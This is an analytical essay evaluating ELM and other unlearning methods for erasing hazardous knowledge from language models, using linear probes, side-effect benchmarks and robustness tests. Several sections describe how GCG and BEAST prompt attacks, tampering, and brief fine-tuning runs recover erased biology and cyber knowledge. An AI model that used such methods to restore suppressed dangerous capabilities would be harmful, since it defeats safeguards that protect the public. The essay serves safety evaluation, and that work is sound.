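ELM trains a model to match a set of output probabilities. This pushes the model to write as a novice would, but does not directly constrain what knowledge the weights retain. A model could meet the target either by losing the knowledge or by learning to imitate a novice whenever the topic comes up, and the training would not distinguish between the two. The claim that the knowledge has been removed therefore depends on the probe results.

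Passing the linear probe test is weak evidence of erasure, as RMU's success on it shows. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics, and the probe reads those activations, so it would probably find nothing even if the weights still held every fact. ELM's result is somewhat better evidence because its training doesn't target the activations. But ELM changes only four early layers and leaves the original weights everywhere else. If the edited layers stop a question from triggering retrieval, a probe on later layers will find nothing, but those later layers may still be able to supply the answer to an input that gets past the edit. The researchers' own account of disrupted early processing is compatible with this possibility, which resembles guidance-based avoidance in image models.

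A linear probe can also miss information in the activations that a weighted sum cannot extract. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which trains a small decoder at each layer to write out the sensitive content as free text and then checks the decoder on held-out examples. Gandikota and colleagues relied on the linear probe, which only has to choose among four answers.

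ELM's fluency training gives another reason for doubt. Gandikota and colleagues write on the project page that when an erased concept comes up, the model should "act like it has never heard of it". An appendix to the paper repeats that ideal, then describes a step for smaller models that conflicts with it. The program adds some version of the line "This is a harmful concept. Let's change the topic" after each prompt about the concept, and trains the model on the text that comes next. The stated purpose is to make the model acknowledge the concept and suggest another subject.

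In one sample output, the ELM model answered a technical question about two families of viruses by saying that the subject "sounds too dangerous to pursue" and proposing to talk about alpha dogs. A model that had never come across the topic would have no grounds for calling it dangerous. Recognising a hazardous topic takes far less knowledge than answering a question about it, so the reply doesn't prove that the model still knows the answer. But the reply is closer to a refusal than to ignorance, and the user can tell from it that someone has tampered with the model on this subject.

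Other researchers have reached conflicting verdicts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) concludes from tests with altered prompts that ELM suppresses outputs without removing the knowledge, and that RMU removes it more robustly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also counts RMU as true erasure, but by a lenient standard under which knowledge is erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. That standard is workable for a company that keeps its weights private, but it leaves out fine-tuning, the most important attack on an open-weight release. RMU fails the stricter definition of knowledge removal, which requires that no test can recover the concept.

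### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

The ELM paper reports a noticeable loss of accuracy in MMLU subjects close to the erased ones. It also says that some replies lack meaningful content or don't fit the question, and that erasing a concept closely entangled with others remains an open problem. In the paper's own comparison, ELM and RMU did similar, slight damage to performance on neighbouring subjects.

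An independent comparison was less favourable to ELM. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from two small models. They tried 100 settings for each method and concept, and asked open-ended questions about both the concept and similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. ELM kept 53.9% of the original accuracy on similar subjects in Gemma-2-2B and 71.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, while RMU kept 77.2% and 86.7%. ELM's greater damage to similar subjects didn't consistently come with more thorough erasure. On the erased concepts, ELM left 15.0% of the original accuracy in Gemma and RMU left 21.8%, but in Llama ELM left 21.2% and RMU only 8.3%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues were introducing their own method, which beat both, but that gave them no obvious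 reason to favour RMU over ELM.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025), which Gandikota co-wrote, measured such side effects more finely. For each topic behind WMDP's biology questions, the researchers ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to turn the articles into about 353,000 multiple-choice questions, so that they could plot how much accuracy a model had lost at each distance from the erased topic. They tested eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, including ELM, RMU and RepNoise.

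All eight lowered accuracy even on topics far from the target, which a single MMLU average tends to hide. Each method had its own pattern of loss, and ELM's looked almost the same in four model families. During training with ELM, accuracy on the erased topics dropped sharply and then partly recovered, while with RMU it kept falling. A developer who stops training at a different point may therefore get a noticeably different model.

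The finding most relevant to innocence is that models that seemed to have forgotten the WMDP questions did much better on questions about the most closely related articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings instead of changing how the model represents the concept, and that some articles only seem related because a word has two meanings (Agent Orange is also a punk band). If the first explanation is right, a low WMDP score is weak evidence that the concept has been erased.

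However, the size of the gap is uncertain. It shrinks when the researchers measure similarity directly instead of by rank. In addition, C is the correct answer to 44% of the generated questions, so a model could score 44% by always choosing C. Rinberg and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after erasure on the same questions. But the bomb-next-door gap is between scores on two different sets of questions, so the bias could account for some of it.

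Even a real gap could count for or against a method. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the closest articles include "Anthrax weaponization" and "Bacillus anthracis", the bacterium that causes the disease. A model that still answers questions about the bacterium has kept knowledge that both a medical student and a weapon-maker need, so the same result shows good specificity and poor innocence. The ELM criteria don't specify where the concept ends, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately let each developer decide the ideal pattern of loss.

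## How erased language models hold up against adversarial prompts and fine-tuning

The test scores in the ELM paper mostly come from non-adversarial questions. Robustness, the fourth ELM criterion, concerns attempts to recover the erased knowledge. An attacker can try this with adversarial prompts or, with access to the weights, by fine-tuning the model.

### Attacks through the prompt

Gandikota and colleagues attacked their ELM models with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a question, makes the model begin its reply with a chosen text. They used WMDP questions without the answer choices, so the models had to write their own answers. The attack succeeded on the original models within 200 steps, but after more than 5,000 steps it had found no string that made the ELM models write about the erased topics. BEAST, a faster attack that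 uses the model's output probabilities to find strings, also failed.

These results suggest that someone who uses a standard prompt search to get a written answer will probably get nothing useful. They don't establish much more, because the paper gives sample replies but no success rate over a set of questions, and it tests only two of the many attacks someone could try.

GCG is also better suited to models that can answer a question but refuse to, which is mostly what researchers use it on. With those models, forcing the first few words of a helpful reply is often enough to get the rest. If ELM interferes with the retrieval of facts, the right opening words may not bring the facts back even when they are still stored in the weights. The paper's own examples also suggest that GCG can fail when knowledge remains. Under GCG, the RMU model produced gibberish and the RepNoise model repeated one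 sentence about software, even though the linear probe had found leftover knowledge in the RepNoise model.

### The fine-tuning test in the ELM paper

An appendix to the ELM paper reports a single fine-tuning attack, in which the researchers trained an ELM model on the original texts about the erased topics. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, compared with 64.4% before erasure, so the attack recovered about 36% of the loss. On cybersecurity, the score rose from 27.2% to 29.4%, compared with 44.3% before erasure, so the attack recovered about 13%.

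Gandikota and colleagues conclude that further training can bring back the erased knowledge, "but it is harder", without saying what it is harder than. The appendix has no matching attack on RMU or RepNoise and omits the number of training steps and examples. One run shows only the minimum an attacker could recover, since an attacker who reaches 42% can change the settings and try again.

### A larger test, with Gandikota as co-author

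Gandikota also took part in a much broader study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team used eight methods, including ELM, to erase dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model per method during training and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

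They then ran 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to work for any question, so a higher score would mean that the model had regained knowledge rather than been pushed towards one particular answer.

For each method, Che and colleagues reported the version with the best balance between erasure and general ability. The scores in the table are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is out of ten.

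| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. The three methods left out of the table ended between 64% and 67% after tampering.

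Before any attack, the ELM model scores at the level of guessing on WMDP and has lost little general ability. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on the study's combined measure, second only to rerouting at 0.96. After the best tampering attack, though, it scored 71% on WMDP, the same as the original model under attack. None of the other seven methods ended with a higher WMDP score.

Prompt attacks also raised ELM's score by 14 points, more than for any other method. Part of that rise may come from better test-taking, since the best prompt attack also added five points to the unedited model's score. Even so, the result weakens the impression left by the GCG and BEAST tests. A multiple-choice score can reflect partial knowledge that a search for a full written answer would miss. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, the 38% reached with prompts matters more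 than the 71% reached with fine-tuning, and it is still far below the original 70%.

According to the abstract, fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. An appendix lists some longer runs, of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples, so the 16-step limit doesn't hold for every attack, but even 50 steps is very little training. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points.

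Those 64 examples came from biology papers selected as non-hazardous. One small update on such papers could hardly teach a model the answers to a quarter of a specialist exam, so the weights must already have held most of that knowledge, blocked in a way that a slight adjustment could undo.

Only TAR held up reasonably well, but the model it produced scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, meaning it could barely hold a conversation. In image models, too, the methods that were hardest to break damaged the model most.

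Fine-tuning results are also useful to developers who never release their weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

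### Why the two fine-tuning results differ

The ELM paper's attack recovered about a third of the lost biology score, while Che and colleagues recovered all of it. The two tests used different models. The scores in the ELM appendix match those for Zephyr-7B, and Che and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also trained ELM themselves, on 1,600 texts instead of 5,000 and with larger added matrices (rank 64 instead of 4).

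The scores don't support the explanation that Che and colleagues trained their copy of ELM badly. By the usual measure, they had erased more before the attacks than the ELM paper did. Their copy scored 24% on the biology questions, while the ELM paper reports 32.2% for its own version of the same Llama model.

The number of attempts is a more likely cause. Che and colleagues ran several fine-tuning attacks with different data and settings and reported the best result, while the ELM paper reports one attack. Using the best result makes sense for judging safety, because a real attacker would also keep it, though it is a poor estimate of how well the average attack works. Zephyr-7B may still be harder to restore than Llama, but neither paper runs the same attack on both.

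### Relearning without the answers

When an attack trains a model on the erased material, there is some doubt about whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it again. Gur-Arieh and colleagues addressed this with a test designed by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They fine-tuned each erased model on text about the concept after removing every passage that answered a test question, so the model couldn't have learned any answers it gave from the new training.

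In Gemma-2-2B, ELM had reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to 15.0% of the original level, and fine-tuning restored it to 85.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 103.1%. The margins of error are 10 to 14 points, so the Llama figure means full recovery, not an improvement. With RMU, accuracy recovered slightly less, to 79.4% in Gemma and 93.2% in Llama. PISCES, the method Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed, limited recovery to 51.5% and 65.4%. The abstract of their November 2025 published version gives a maximum robustness gain of 41%, up from 38% in the preprint, so the final figures may differ slightly.

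Gur-Arieh and colleagues left adversarial prompts out of their evaluation because the prompts had so little effect in preliminary tests. That small effect agrees with the GCG and BEAST results in the ELM paper. A model can resist adversarial prompts almost completely and still regain nearly all the erased knowledge after a little fine-tuning.

PISCES looks for the directions in the weights that encode the concept and edits them, whereas ELM trains the model towards different outputs. PISCES's better results suggest that the weakness is partly due to current methods and that erasure after training could become more robust.

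Later work by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that some of the knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. Most erasure methods edit later layers and leave the embeddings alone. The researchers broke the embeddings down into components shared by small groups of tokens and subtracted those that belonged to the concept. This changed the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary.

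Suslik and colleagues then fine-tuned the erased models on a few paragraphs about each concept. Llama models erased with earlier methods went back to answering 70% to 76% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Those erased with the embedding edit and a matching edit to later layers answered 35% correctly, ten points above guessing. Suslik and colleagues did not test ELM, but it has the gap they describe because it changes only a few early layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Fine-tuning on a few paragraphs is a mild test, so these results don't show how well their method would withstand a longer attack.

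### Filtering the training data instead

Researchers can judge how thoroughly a topic has been erased from a model by comparing that model with one never trained on the topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dangerous biology.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small classifier then screened the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

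O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on dangerous biology. The models showed substantial resistance throughout the 10,000-step attack. The researchers reported that this was more than ten times the resistance achieved by safeguards added after training.

The comparison suggests that erasure does not make a model as ignorant as one that never read the material. If it did, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning, which evidently takes thousands of fine-tuning steps. The models that Che and colleagues attacked recovered within 50 steps. The two studies used different models and attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues did not include ELM, but these differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

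The post-training safeguards they did test were two forms of circuit breaking, the method that narrowly beat ELM on Che and colleagues' combined measure. Both quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that downloads an erased model and fine-tunes it on its own documents might accidentally undo the erasure.

The ELM paper dismisses filtering because it requires retraining that is "costly at scale". O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training. Both statements are correct. Filtering adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model, but a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model has to repeat the entire training.

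By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing one concept from a slightly larger model with ELM takes 1.1 × 10¹⁶, so retraining takes roughly two million times as much computation. Gandikota compared retraining to rebuilding a beach to get rid of one coin, but that comparison applies to a model that has already been trained. Filtering the data before the first training run keeps the concept out of a model that the developer was going to train anyway.

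Filtering has limits of its own, besides the need to know in advance what to leave out:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, they did well.
- O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Nudity may be closer to the second kind, which would help to explain why filtering only partly worked for Stable Diffusion 2.0.
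- The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get, and they note that the WMDP material cost over $200,000 to produce.
- The models were much weaker than other open models of their size, and nobody can assume that the results carry over to stronger ones.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage in the prompt, which filtering alone did not do. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection across the attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer. A safeguard added after training can therefore be worth having on a filtered model, even if it is weak by itself.

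### What Gandikota and his co-authors claim for safety

The ELM paper's impact statement says that unlearning has "an important place" in safety but "should not be the only approach". It warns that erasing harmful knowledge with ELM "may create a false sense of security", because a model could retain knowledge that the paper's measurements miss. Pham and colleagues had used the same phrase about ESD and similar methods. The statement adds that the researchers tested ELM only in English, and that someone could misuse it to remove legitimate knowledge without telling users.

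The abstract of the same paper describes ELM more confidently, as having "strong robustness to adversarial attacks". That is a reasonable description of the GCG and BEAST results, but not of the fine-tuning results. Someone who read only the ELM paper would think that fine-tuning recovers about a third of the lost biology score. Che and colleagues' study, which Gandikota co-authored, found a much worse result. It first appeared in February 2025, but the July 2025 revision of the ELM paper doesn't cite it.

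O'Brien and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that methods applied after training rarely change a model's internal representations deeply enough to prevent recovery. They quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. The one-step recoveries fit that description well. The results for PISCES and for edited embeddings suggest that it doesn't always apply, though some of the knowledge came back even with those methods.

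Che and colleagues recommend testing language models with attacks stronger than the ones a developer expects, just as structural engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. The ELM paper defines its robustness criterion by adversarial prompts alone. But fine-tuning is an ordinary use of an open-weight model, since adapting the weights is one of the main reasons people download them.
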